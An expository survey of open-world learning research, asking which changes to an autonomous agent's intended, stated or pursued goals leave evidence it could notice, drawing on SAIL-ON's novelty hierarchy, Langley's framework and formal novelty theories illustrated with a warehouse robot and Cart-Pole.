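# Which changes to its own goals an autonomous agent can notice

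## Agents, goals and the detection of novelty

An autonomous agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, without a person directing each step. Examples include a delivery robot and a program that works through a coding task overnight. The objective can change while the agent is working. The people who set the task may start to want something else, someone may rewrite the instruction, or the agent's behaviour may shift towards a different end. Whether the agent can notice the change depends on what it observes and what it stores.

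Research on open-world learning studies how agents detect and adapt to unforeseen changes, almost entirely changes outside the agent. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, studies how the goal a system ends up with can differ from the one its designers gave it. It usually takes the standpoint of an outside observer.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, counts a thermostat as autonomous in a very narrow context and a robot vacuum cleaner in a somewhat wider one. Humans are the most autonomous, because they can sometimes revise their motivations and values as well as their understanding of the world.

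### The loop of observation and action

One example of an agent is a warehouse robot whose operators have told it to bring blue crates to the dock. It has a camera, wheels and a gripper. Its memory holds a map, a task file with the instruction, and a log of where it went and what it carried. A scanner at the dock adds a point to the robot's score for every blue crate that arrives. At each step the camera supplies an image, the robot picks a move, the move changes something in the warehouse, and the next image shows part of the result.

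Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this loop in a standard mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the true condition of the warehouse at time $t$, including the crates behind a shelf that the camera cannot see. The observation $o_t$ is the image and the action $a_t$ is the move. The interaction history collects what has come in and gone out so far:

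$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A policy turns this history and the task $g$ into a choice of action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$. The agent must work out from $h_t$ what sort of environment it is in, whereas Zhu supplies $g$ from outside and holds it fixed within an episode. The robot can therefore discover that the warehouse differs from what it expected, but not that the task does. Without that assumption, we have to ask what the robot could learn about its task from its observation history, meaning everything it has received, done and stored, including the task file and the score.

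An observation can only surprise an agent that expected something else. Expectations come from the world model, the agent's internal means of predicting what it will observe after an action. The robot's world model might predict, for instance, that a left turn at the end of aisle 3 brings the dock door into view. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that competent agents must have something of the kind. Suppose an agent can handle goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and that its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$. Its choices then fix the probability $P$ of every transition in the environment to within

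$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability one half and a flawless agent that can complete 51 sub-goals in a row, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and inferring the probabilities from the branch it prefers. Richens and colleagues show that this method cannot work for an agent that plans only for the immediate next step.

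The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the transition probabilities never change. It shows that an outside algorithm can extract a world model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent can consult that model and flag a change. A world model also predicts what will happen without representing what ought to happen, so the agent's goal can change without making any of the model's predictions wrong.

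### Three goals that can change separately

The word "goal" can mean three things in the warehouse. The *intended goal* is what the people responsible want the robot to achieve. Here, the managers want the blue crates, which hold export orders, at the dock in time for the evening truck. The *stated goal* is whatever conveys that wish to the robot, in this case the line in the task file and the points from the scanner. The *pursued goal* is the objective that best describes what the robot's behaviour actually promotes. This may be "bring blue crates to the dock", but if blue crates have always stood in aisle 4, it may equally be "bring whatever stands in aisle 4 to the dock".

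Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make nearly the same distinctions using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including that nothing breaks and the mug arrives on time. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with a penalty for slowness and a bonus for keeping clear of other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. A pursued goal goes a step beyond the revealed specification because it interprets that behaviour. *Goal misspecification* occurs when the stated goal fails to capture the intended one. *Goal misgeneralization*, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, occurs when a system learns a goal that looks right in training but proves wrong in use, which can happen even when the stated goal is perfect.

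Each of the three can change while the other two stay the same. For example, suppose the haulage firm moves its evening pickup to the side gate. The managers now want the blue crates there, but nobody edits the task file and the robot still goes to the dock, so only the intended goal has changed.

Now suppose the pickup is back at the dock, and a technician updating the file at noon types "red" instead of "blue". This changes only the stated goal. The managers still want what they wanted before, and the robot keeps fetching blue crates until evening because it reads the file only at the start of a shift.

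The pursued goal can change while the wish and the instruction stay the same. Suppose an engineer retrains the robot's controller overnight on new data, and the next morning the robot hauls every crate in aisle 4 to the dock, whatever the colour.

Whether the robot can notice a change in its goals therefore depends on which of the three changes occurred, because the evidence for each is in a different place. Evidence of the moved pickup might appear in what people do, or in crates piling up at the dock. The typing error is in the task file, where anything that opens the file can read it. The effects of the retrained controller appear in the delivery log. A robot that reread its instruction every minute would quickly find the technician's error but would learn nothing about the side gate.

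The pursued goal is the most contested of these notions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. On their definition, the system need not represent the goal internally, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but the conditions are severe: full observability, an agent that both maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and an observer free to design the test environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

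These doubts apply more to identifying a goal than to noticing that it has changed. If the robot passed over red crates in March but loads them in May, under the same instruction and in the same aisles, then "bring blue crates" described its behaviour in March but no longer does. One can tell this without knowing what goal it pursues now.

### Open-world learning and SAIL-ON

Much of the vocabulary for describing how agents notice change comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its manager, Ted Senator, introduced it in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) with the example of a chess game whose rules change midway. The program would have to notice that the board had grown, or that the object was now to capture all the opponent's pawns.

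DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed on 15 March 2019. It defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. The robot's map is an explicit assumption, while the dryness of the floor is an implicit one that its designers may never have written down. The work was planned to last 42 months, with a first phase of 18 months and two more of 12 months each. One group of teams would build novelty generators, programs that insert unexpected changes into a game or another test domain, and would sort these changes by a shared "novelty hierarchy". A second group would build agents to cope with the changes, and a government team would check the results.

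Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) recount in *Introduction to open-world AI* that, before SAIL-ON, the same researchers had often designed both the agent and its test, so they could largely anticipate the novelties. To prevent this, the programme put a firewall between its ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. It ran until 2023, in domains that included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. Holder and colleagues describe the field's subject as sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance, which the agent must handle by itself and with little experience of the new conditions. This rules out the usual remedy for self-driving cars, in which developers collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the software and send out a new version.

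Handling a novelty has three parts. *Detection* establishes that a change has occurred, *characterization* says what it is, and *accommodation* adjusts to it. The warehouse robot detects a novelty when it registers that it is overshooting its stops. It characterizes the novelty by deciding whether the floor is wet or its tyres are worn, and it accommodates by braking earlier or heading for the workshop. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, regard characterization as necessary for choosing a fitting response.

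Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON, the ability to characterize novelties did not significantly help agents adapt, and good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents kept performing well because their method never relied on the detail that had changed. Similarly, a robot with a good steering controller holds its course over a wet patch whether or not it detects the water. But this kind of resilience depends on a fixed standard, in this case the dock towards which the robot corrects its course. If the managers decide they want the crates at the side gate instead, the robot's steering will still direct it to the dock, and it will struggle to adapt without detecting the change.

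A detector can raise a *false alarm*, reporting a change when nothing has changed, or it can *miss* a change that did occur. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the robot flags a new floor surface at the slightest skid, it will miss few wet patches but will often interrupt its operators with false alarms.

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes a test of whether an agent can detect novelty. The agent works through a series of problems, which begin to come from a changed distribution at a point unknown to it. After each problem, it reports the probability that a change has occurred, and a report above a set threshold counts as an alarm. Common statistics mislead here. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates before and after the change, is 0.5 both for an agent that always sounds the alarm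 and for one that never does, though neither has detected anything. Pinto and colleagues therefore count a detection as correct only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. For those trials, they also count how many changed problems went by before the first alarm. The test is easier than a warehouse in one respect, because the agents know that each trial contains only one change.

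### Langley's problem and the question of evidence

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) states the whole problem most clearly. The givens are an agent architecture, expertise that supports acceptable performance in a range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade that performance. The task is to find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will make performance acceptable again.

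Langley derives four abilities from this statement and illustrates them with an unmanned underwater vehicle. *Performance* uses existing expertise to pursue tasks, such as collecting objects from the seabed. *Monitoring* compares observations with expectations and picks out anomalies in the surroundings (the sonar has become unreliable) and in the agent's own behaviour (the vehicle veers to the right). *Diagnosis* proposes possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and selects among them. *Repair* revises the faulty part of the expertise, for example with a new model of the propeller.

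Monitoring already covers the agent's own behaviour, so it is the natural place to look for changed goals. Yet the veering vehicle still has its original goal, and its odd behaviour is a symptom of faulty hardware or water conditions. The problem statement also assumes a fixed standard of acceptable performance. A change counts only if it makes performance worse, and the agent responds by revising its expertise. In the warehouse, the score would keep rising after the pickup moved to the side gate, so a monitor that tracked the score would detect nothing wrong. Langley later argued that a full theory must also cover changes in an agent's own motives, and called this "unexplored territory". The example is a drone that damages its rotors, can no longer reach some of its objectives, and might reasonably come to value others. The drone makes that revision itself in response to events. Detecting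 a revision that the agent did not make, or that happened without its noticing, is a further problem.

To monitor for changes, an agent also needs something to compare. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, point out that an agent has access to the world only through its perception, so it cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in regions it has never processed. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of who observes them, and accept that a novelty can therefore exist without any change in what the agent observes.

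An agent can also receive evidence of a change and fail to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that always visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another, although its observations included those penalties. A better detector could in principle fix this failure, but no detector could help an agent that receives no evidence. The first step is therefore to establish which changes in the intended, stated and pursued goals leave evidence available to the agent.

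## Where goals stand in the SAIL-ON classification

SAIL-ON's shared novelty hierarchy has an entry called "goals", but in its settled form that entry concerns the goals of other agents, not changes in an agent's own goal.

The first version, from 2019, had nine types: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Langley takes them from a presentation to prospective bidders. The list included "goals" with no indication of whose goals were meant. DARPA offered this prototype as a starting point and conceded that the order might be wrong and levels might be missing or redundant. It also suspected that other dimensions mattered, such as how often a change occurs and whether it is local or global.

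A working group of SAIL-ON researchers later reduced the nine types to eight levels, which are listed in a table in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023). Three of the old types are now part of every level's definition, since each level covers "new classes, attributes, or representations" of something. Agents, actions and events have their own levels, but capabilities and context do not. The old "environment" has become "rules", meaning constraints on every entity at once, though other versions keep the earlier name. Goals remain, but level 7 now covers only "external agent objectives". In the table, rules, goals and events belong to the programme's third and last phase.

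Two papers illustrate the levels with examples. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds one novelty for each level to Angry Birds, a game in which the player destroys pigs by firing birds from a slingshot. These novelties include Air Turbulence, a patch of air that pushes up whatever flies through it, which the paper counts as an external agent. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated mission in which an AI system flies a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two missile launchers.

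| Level | What changes | Gamage and colleagues: Angry Birds | Chadwick and colleagues: fighter jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | A pig or block has a new colour | A civilian town lies near the target |
| 2. Agents | Other entities that have goals | A fan blows objects from left to right | The ammunition store gains an armed defender |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | Air Turbulence pushes up harder | A launcher becomes mobile |
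| 4. Relations | Static relations between entities | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left | A sensor breaks and sends the jet no data |
| 5. Interactions | Dynamic behaviour that affects several entities | Round wooden objects repel their own kind and attract others | A sensor sends the jet false data |
| 6. Rules or environments | Conditions that hold for everything | Gravity is inverted | Every entity fires only after a delay |
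| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to do | Air Turbulence pushes objects down instead of up | A launcher stops guarding the store and hunts the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes of state that no agent chooses | A storm begins when the first bird dies | An enemy jet appears in mid-mission |

Few testbeds covered the seventh level, goals. In the survey by Gamage and colleagues, a Monopoly simulator covered the first three levels, two grid-world testbeds covered two and three, and a Minecraft dataset covered only objects.

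### Whose goals level 7 covers

In both examples of a goal novelty, the agent under test keeps its own goal. The Angry Birds player still has to destroy the pigs, and the jet still has to destroy the store. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a second robot that used to clear crates out of the aisles and now stacks them there. Our robot would have to find new routes, but its instruction to bring blue crates to the dock would not change.

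Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a version of the list from about January 2022, with the notes that guided the teams generating novelties. The list defines a goal novelty as a change in the purpose of an agent other than the *point-of-view agent*, SAIL-ON's name for the agent under test. The notes allow one exception. A new goal for the team or for the tested agent is in scope if the domain already has team members who alter goals and one of them communicates the new goal. Molineaux and colleagues add that it may be communicated through a directive or a change in observable reward, and that test designers may choose whether to include such cases.

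Suppose the warehouse has a dispatcher who often changes the robot's orders. If the dispatcher radios the robot to take the blue crates to the side gate, the change is in scope. If the haulage firm moves its pickup and nobody tells the robot, the change is out of scope, although the managers' wishes have changed in the same way. The overnight retraining that left the robot hauling everything in aisle 4 is also out of scope, because no team member gave the robot a new goal.

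The exception therefore covers only changes in the stated goal that reach the agent through a team member. An agent can notice a new directive by reading its messages, with little need for a detector. A changed reward is harder to notice, because the agent has to work out that points are now awarded by a different rule.

Chadwick and colleagues, who worked within the programme, write that the tested agent keeps its goal because changing it "defeats the purpose of the experiment". They do not elaborate, but the reason seems fairly clear from the scoring. Gamage and colleagues measure how far an agent's pass rate recovers after the tasks change partway through a trial. An agent passes a task by destroying every pig with the birds provided. If the goal changed halfway through to sparing the pigs, the old pass rate would fall for an agent that understood the change and stay high for one that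 missed it. The experimenters could rescore the second half, but then the scores for the two halves would measure different things.

Keeping the agent's own goal fixed is sound experimental control, because it isolates how well the agent copes with a changed world. But an agent could score perfectly on all eight levels while being unable to notice any change in its own goal.

This outcome is odd, given the programme's original complaints. In its 2019 call, DARPA faulted current research for relying on training data in which nothing changed, and named the environment, goals and context as the "most important" things that stayed fixed. It also objected that open-set classification methods, which let a classifier recognise that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows, did not apply to changes of environment, task, context or goals during execution. The call also listed a game's objectives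 among the things that a novelty generator might alter.

Yet the same document focuses the programme on violated assumptions in the agent's "model of the external world". Senator similarly said in TechWell's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Dynamic Environments* (2019) that a system should detect, characterize and adapt to a change in the world, then update its model of the world. A system could do all four without checking whether its task had changed.

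The two positions are compatible for a board game. The rules define what counts as winning, so a player can treat a new winning condition as another fact about the outside world. This is harder to say of the warehouse, because the managers' wishes are not a property of the building, and the robot has no rulebook where it could learn that the truck now stops at the side gate.

### Goal novelty as a change of score

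Molineaux and colleagues take the board-game view in their formal version of the eight levels, which divides an environment into two parts. The *domain* holds the dynamics, which cover what kinds of thing exist, what each agent can do, and which events and processes happen without anyone choosing them. The *scenario generator* produces the situations agents face. It draws the objects and their starting values, often at random, and contains a *performance calculation*, a formula that scores how well each agent has done.

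An *R-transformation* changes the domain. Molineaux and colleagues define thirty of these, such as adding an action, removing one of an action's preconditions or changing the frequency of an event. In the warehouse, a new rule that the gripper cannot lift wet crates would be an R-transformation. A *T-transformation* changes the scenario generator. Five of the six T-transformations alter starting conditions, such as where the crates stand each morning, and the sixth replaces the performance calculation. The letters come from a theory of creativity, in which R stands for the rules that constrain a universe and T for the rules for traversing it.

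We can write an environment as $(d, x, q)$, where $d$ is the domain, $q$ is the performance calculation and $x$ is the rest of the scenario generator. Replacing the calculation with $q'$ then has the effect

$$(d, x, q) \longrightarrow (d, x, q').$$

Formally, a sequence of transformations contains goal novelty if and only if at least one of them is a replacement of this kind. The replacement does not change $d$.

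The example that Molineaux and colleagues give is a variant of Cart-Pole, a standard control problem in which a player pushes a cart to and fro to keep a pole balanced on it. Their variant allows several carts and several agents. At the start, agent $a$ receives the negative sum of the squared pole angles on the carts it controls:

$$q(a) = -\sum_{c \in C(a)} \theta_c^2.$$

The best possible score is zero, for poles that stand exactly upright. An agent wins when its pole is nearly upright and its cart has almost stopped.

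The transformation adds a clock that starts at zero and rises steadily. It replaces the old formula with the clock's reading, so $q'(a)$ is the time elapsed. Molineaux and colleagues describe this as rewarding an agent for lasting without winning or losing.

To see how much this changes, take two players with one cart each. The first steadies its pole at an angle of 0.05, brings its cart to rest and wins after 4 units of time. The second keeps its cart rolling for 60 units with the pole at an angle of 0.2, and neither wins nor loses. Under the old formula the first player does better, with −0.0025 against −0.04. Under the new one the second player does better, with 60 against 4. (This assumes that a win ends the round. The transformation contains nothing that stops the clock.)

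The clock is an addition to the dynamics, so the example mixes both types of transformation. But the carts and poles move exactly as before. A player that had mastered the original game would still predict their motion correctly, and it would go on winning quickly and scoring badly. Even if it could see the new clock, it could not infer from that alone that the score now depended on the time.

The formal definition also leaves open whose goal has changed. The same formula is used to score every agent, and its single free variable stands for whichever agent the examiners are scoring. When the Cart-Pole example replaces this formula, the standard changes for all agents, including the one being tested. The informal definition of level 7 excludes that case unless somebody communicates the new goal. The language permits if-then formulas, so a designer could change the scoring for the other agents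 only. However, the test for goal novelty requires only that the formula be replaced, whatever the new one contains. Doubling every score would pass, although the best way to play would stay the same.

A score also differs from a purpose, and Air Turbulence pushes without using a score. The most natural way to write Air Turbulence's reversal in this framework is to change the effects of its action, and a change in the effects of another agent's action is level 3. The example that Gamage and colleagues chose for level 7 would then fail the formal test for that level, while the Cart-Pole example passes the test but fits the informal definition badly. Molineaux and colleagues grant that practitioners may reasonably disagree with their definitions, and on goals the disagreement seems to be about more than wording. The informal definition concerns what another agent is trying to do, which is its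 pursued goal, while the formal one concerns the rule by which examiners judge an agent. That rule is at most a stated goal, and only if the agent receives it.

The framework cannot express whether the agent receives it. Molineaux and colleagues call this a known failing. Their language does not describe which aspects of the state an agent can observe, so it cannot describe changes in observability either, such as a robot gaining or losing awareness of its location through GPS. Nor can it describe whether an agent sees its score. A single replacement of the formula may therefore describe games that differ greatly in what the player can notice: one in which a referee announces the new scoring, one in which the player sees its points but gets no explanation, or one in which only the examiners know.

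Molineaux and colleagues describe environments from outside the agent because they wanted to put very different agents through the same change and compare the results. If novelty depends on an agent's own experience, as in the definitions of Boult and colleagues, two agents face the same novelty only if they have identical histories. Molineaux and colleagues also wanted a machine to produce the changes, because experts who write novelties by hand are limited by what they can imagine. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) sets out a six-step process in which a developer uses the group's generator to find novelties, and reports experiments in Monopoly and in VizDoom, a test environment based on the shooter Doom. The framework suits examiners, who know how an agent is scored because they wrote the scoring rule.

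### Langley's constraint transformations

Langley's 2019 scheme sorts changes by the part of the environment they alter. *Spatio-temporal transformations* change the extent of the space or the conditions that vary across it, such as the salinity of seawater or the traction of a road. *Structural transformations* change what kinds of thing exist and what attributes they have. They can also change what agents perceive and believe, such as who they take to be an ally. *Process transformations* change how things behave over time, including how agents act and sense. *Constraint transformations* change the natural laws that govern the rest, and can also change agents' goals and values or a group's norms. In a footnote, Langley assigns both "goals" and "context" from the list of nine to constraints on agents.

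Langley illustrates a change of goals and values with the priority of collecting samples, and a change of norms with new rules for a race. Langley defines the underlying "mental constraints" as preferences on the behaviour of *nonprimary* agents, meaning all agents except the one under study, although the first example sounds like a new mission for the agent under study, say a planetary rover. In a footnote, Langley acknowledges that each agent may have mental processes that control its decisions, but sets them aside. Changes to abilities, meaning control and perception, can affect the primary agent as well as the others. The scheme therefore clearly covers a worn wheel or a blinded camera on the tested rover, but it covers a change in the rover's values only on a generous reading.

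The scheme has one advantage over the formal framework of Molineaux and colleagues. Because it counts perception as a process, a new blind spot is an ordinary process transformation. On the generous reading, the scheme could therefore fully describe a silent change of goal as a change in the standard that no perceptual process detected. But Langley gives only broad outlines and proposes no specific formalism, so the scheme does not determine when such a change leaves a trace.

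### How much the levels mean

A change at level 7 is not necessarily harder to notice than a change at level 1. Langley read the 2019 order as a tentative ranking and hypothesized from it that agents would recover more easily from changes in categories and attributes than from changes in interactions and capabilities. The eight levels do not support even a tentative ranking. Molineaux and colleagues keep the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons, and they neither require nor expect any hierarchical relationship among the levels. Chadwick and colleagues accept that complexity rises from level to level in one sense, but deny that detection, characterization or accommodation must become harder.

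The programme's teams instead graded difficulty within each level as easy, medium or hard. For the fighter jet, Chadwick and colleagues propose missile ranges that average 50, 55 and 60 kilometres for the three grades. According to Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, these grades describe how hard a novelty is to accommodate, so a novelty graded "hard" may still be easy to detect. The earlier paper by Doctor and colleagues had applied the grades to detection as well.

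The boundaries between levels are also unclear. When Air Turbulence pushes harder, Gamage and colleagues classify the change under actions. When a missile launcher gains a longer range, Chadwick and colleagues classify it under agents, and Molineaux and colleagues do the same when the other players in Cart-Pole push with a different force. In all three cases, another agent acts with more or less power than before. Chadwick and colleagues list a launcher that becomes mobile under actions, and under interactions if it also moves closer to the jet. They acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels and say that they chose the best fit. The numbering also varies, with Gamage and colleagues putting interactions fourth and relations fifth.

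Formal definitions were meant to settle which category a novelty belongs to, but they have only partly succeeded. Molineaux and colleagues report that the way a designer describes an environment has sometimes moved a novelty from one category to another. An earlier framework by two of them compared the environments before and after a change, ignoring the path between them. That left less room for reinterpretation, but the framework could not reproduce the intuitive categories, including goals.

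This problem especially affects goals. Gamage and colleagues would call it a change in Air Turbulence's action if a bird crossing the patch of air flew higher than usual, but a change in its goal if the bird were driven downwards. In both cases, the player sees only that the bird missed its expected path. The cases differ because the designers chose to treat a patch of air as having a purpose. According to the notes of January 2022, people will disagree about what "goal-oriented" means, and "that is fine".

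This is more of a problem for an agent that has to classify the change itself. Molineaux and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned its own description of the environment may define the original environment differently from a human observer, even though both descriptions fit the same observations. The warehouse robot and its operators could agree on every camera image and still disagree about whether the robot in the next aisle has a new goal or just a stronger motor.

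## When a change in the world reaches the agent's observations

The SAIL-ON levels sort changes by what has changed, so they don't specify whether the agent receives any sign of the change. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the 2021 conference version of the framework by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, instead distinguishes changes that exist only in the world from changes that show up in the agent's observations. It also distinguishes whether the agent registers the change.

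### World, observation and agent novelty

At time $t$ the world is in a state $w_t$, which Boult and colleagues represent as a list of $d'$ numbers. A *perceptual operator* $P$ turns this state into the observation $x_t = P(w_t)$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is at most $d'$. For the warehouse robot, $w_t$ would include the contents of every crate and the grip of the floor, and $P$ would include the camera and any software that processes its images before the control program receives them. Boult and colleagues count everything in $P$ as external to the agent. If the image software crops the side gate out of every picture, the robot has no access to the gate, even when the lens points at it.

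The agent also has an internal state $s_t$. Its *state recognition function* takes the new observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action:

$$(s_t, a_t) = f_t(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

$N$ is the set of internal states that count as the agent's judgment that the world is novel. $N$ may be empty, in which case the agent cannot report a change, whatever it observes.

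Deciding whether something is new requires a record of what came before. Boult and colleagues use the *experience tensor* $E_t$, which lists every world state the agent has been through. This record is kept outside the agent and includes details the agent never perceived or has since forgotten. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) apply the framework to video and note that a system with a small memory will treat a forgotten state as new when that state recurs, although an outside observer may recognize it.

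The comparison itself uses two *dissimilarity functions*, both of which depend on the task $\mathcal{T}$. $D_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ compares complete world states, while $D_{o,\mathcal{T}}$ compares only what passes through $P$. A new state $\check{w}$ is a *world novelty* if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_{w,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

and an *observation novelty* if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_{o,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o.$$

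The minimum selects the closest precedent. Suppose floor grip is all that matters, the robot has worked on floors with grips between 0.60 and 0.65, and the threshold $\delta_w$ is 0.10. A wet floor with a grip of 0.40 is a world novelty because it differs from the nearest floor in the record by 0.20, which exceeds the threshold. The comparison can also cover frequencies and sequences, so a change in how often blue crates arrive may count as novel even if no new kind of object appears.

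An *agent novelty* occurs when $f_t$ puts the agent into a state in $N$ or cannot match the observation to any internal state. A confident mistake, such as the robot taking a new type of crate for a familiar one, does not count because the robot has not registered anything as new.

Regret is the performance lost by acting as the agent did instead of in the best available way. *World regret*, $R_{w,\mathcal{T}}$, compares the action with the best one given the true state of the world. *Observation regret*, $R_{o,\mathcal{T}}$, compares it with the best that any agent could have done with the same observations. A robot that skids on a film of oil too clear for its camera to detect has high world regret, because slowing down would have been better, but low observation regret, because nothing in the image favoured slowing down. *Agent regret*, $R_{f,\mathcal{T}}$, is regret from the agent's own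 standpoint. Only an oracle, an observer with access to the truth, can compute world regret, though the agent may be able to approximate it.

### Eight combinations

Each of the three kinds of novelty can be present or absent, which gives eight cases.

| In the world | In the observation | Registered by the agent | Name | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The floor is wet, and the robot skids and reports a change |
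| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | The robot skids and reports nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | Someone rearranges a locked storeroom, and the robot reports a change by a lucky guess |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | Someone rearranges the storeroom, and the robot reports nothing |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A transmission glitch garbles the image of a familiar aisle, and the robot reports a change |
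| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The same glitch occurs, and the robot reports nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Faux | The robot reports a change in a familiar aisle that it sees clearly |
| No | No | No | No novelty | An ordinary shift |

Prijatelj and colleagues call the lucky guess *unverifiable novelty*. They point out that an agent may also be right because its designers built in some prior knowledge. Either way, the agent cannot confirm its judgment from what it currently senses, though it may be able to do so later by turning the camera.

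Ignored novelty is common in practice. In the same work, video classifiers had to recognise human activities while new activities arrived in ten batches. One classifier received the correct labels after each batch but still called nearly everything in the next batch familiar, even though the new activities were visible in the video. Its accuracy looked respectable only because most clips were familiar. In the test set for the sixth batch, 163 of 5,055 clips showed new activities, so a system that never raised an alarm would have been right 97% of the time.

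Two more labels depend on regret. A novelty is *managed* if it has minimal effect on performance, and a *nuisance* if world regret and observation regret differ significantly. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from software that transcribes documents. If a text switches to another language with the same alphabet, the software can keep transcribing the characters, so the novelty is managed. If the software keeps reading a stain as a letter, the stain is a nuisance.

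Whether something is imperceptible depends on the agent and its position. An ordinary camera cannot record infrared light, but another sensor could. Prijatelj and colleagues also describe a team game in which all the players stop and stare at something off camera, so a viewer can see the effect but not its cause. An agent's habits can also keep it from noticing a change. In one *NovGrid* test environment (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), lava that used to end the game becomes harmless, which may open shorter routes. An agent that has learned to avoid lava will never step on it, so it will never find out that the lava is now safe.

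### What Cart-Pole shows

Boult and colleagues try out their definitions on standard Cart-Pole, with one cart and one pole. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the pole's length, the strength of a push (10 units) and any steady sideways force on the cart (normally zero). The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every 0.02 seconds it pushes left or right, and it fails if the pole tips beyond 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

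Simply subtracting one world state from another would be a poor measure of dissimilarity, because the result would depend on the choice of units, and two rounds of the same game with different starting positions would count as different worlds. Boult and colleagues therefore put both worlds into the same observed state, apply the same push and compare what happens next:

$$D_{o,\mathcal{T}}(w,\check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(T(M(w,\check{x}_t),a_t^*)) - P(T(M(\check{w},\check{x}_t),a_t^*))\big)^2\Big].$$

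Here $M(w,\check{x}_t)$ is the world $w$ with its observable values reset to $\check{x}_t$, $T$ advances the world by one step, and $a_t^*$ is the push that would be best in the old world $w$. The average is over the states the agent meets in the new world $\check{w}$. The result is the prediction error of an agent that is expert in the old world but is now in the new one.

The test agent simulates both pushes and picks the one that should bring the pole closer to upright and still. It never updates its simulation, so when the strength of a push changes, its predictions are wrong, and the error grows with the change. If we ignore the pole's swing, a push of 10 adds about 0.2 to the velocity of a cart of mass 1 in one time step, while a push of 15 adds about 0.3. The forecast is therefore off by about 0.1, but the pole stays up. Performance suffers only when a push is too weak to counter gravity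 or so strong that it immediately throws the pole past the limit.

A steady sideways force also produces prediction errors, but performance falls too. The two cases probably differ because the agent only chooses which way to push. When the pole leans left, the agent should push left whether its pushes are weak or strong, but a sideways force can change which direction is better. Once the force exceeds 10, no sequence of pushes can keep the pole up.

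For the third case, Boult and colleagues imagine a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never affect the first. Changing the hidden pole makes $D_w$ positive and leaves $D_o$ at zero. The agent's observations do not change, its predictions remain correct and its pole stays up, so the novelty is imperceptible and managed. If the task also required the agent to detect changes in the hidden pole, world regret would rise but observation regret would not, and the change would be an imperceptible nuisance.

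Prediction error can thus occur without a loss of performance, and vice versa. An agent that monitored only its score would miss the stronger push, and one that monitored only its predictions would miss the hidden pole, however much the pole affected its performance. Boult and colleagues calculated the dissimilarities with full knowledge of both worlds, so these results show what evidence exists, but they stress that a real agent has no access to the true $D_o$ and rarely stores all its inputs.

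### Failing without seeing anything new

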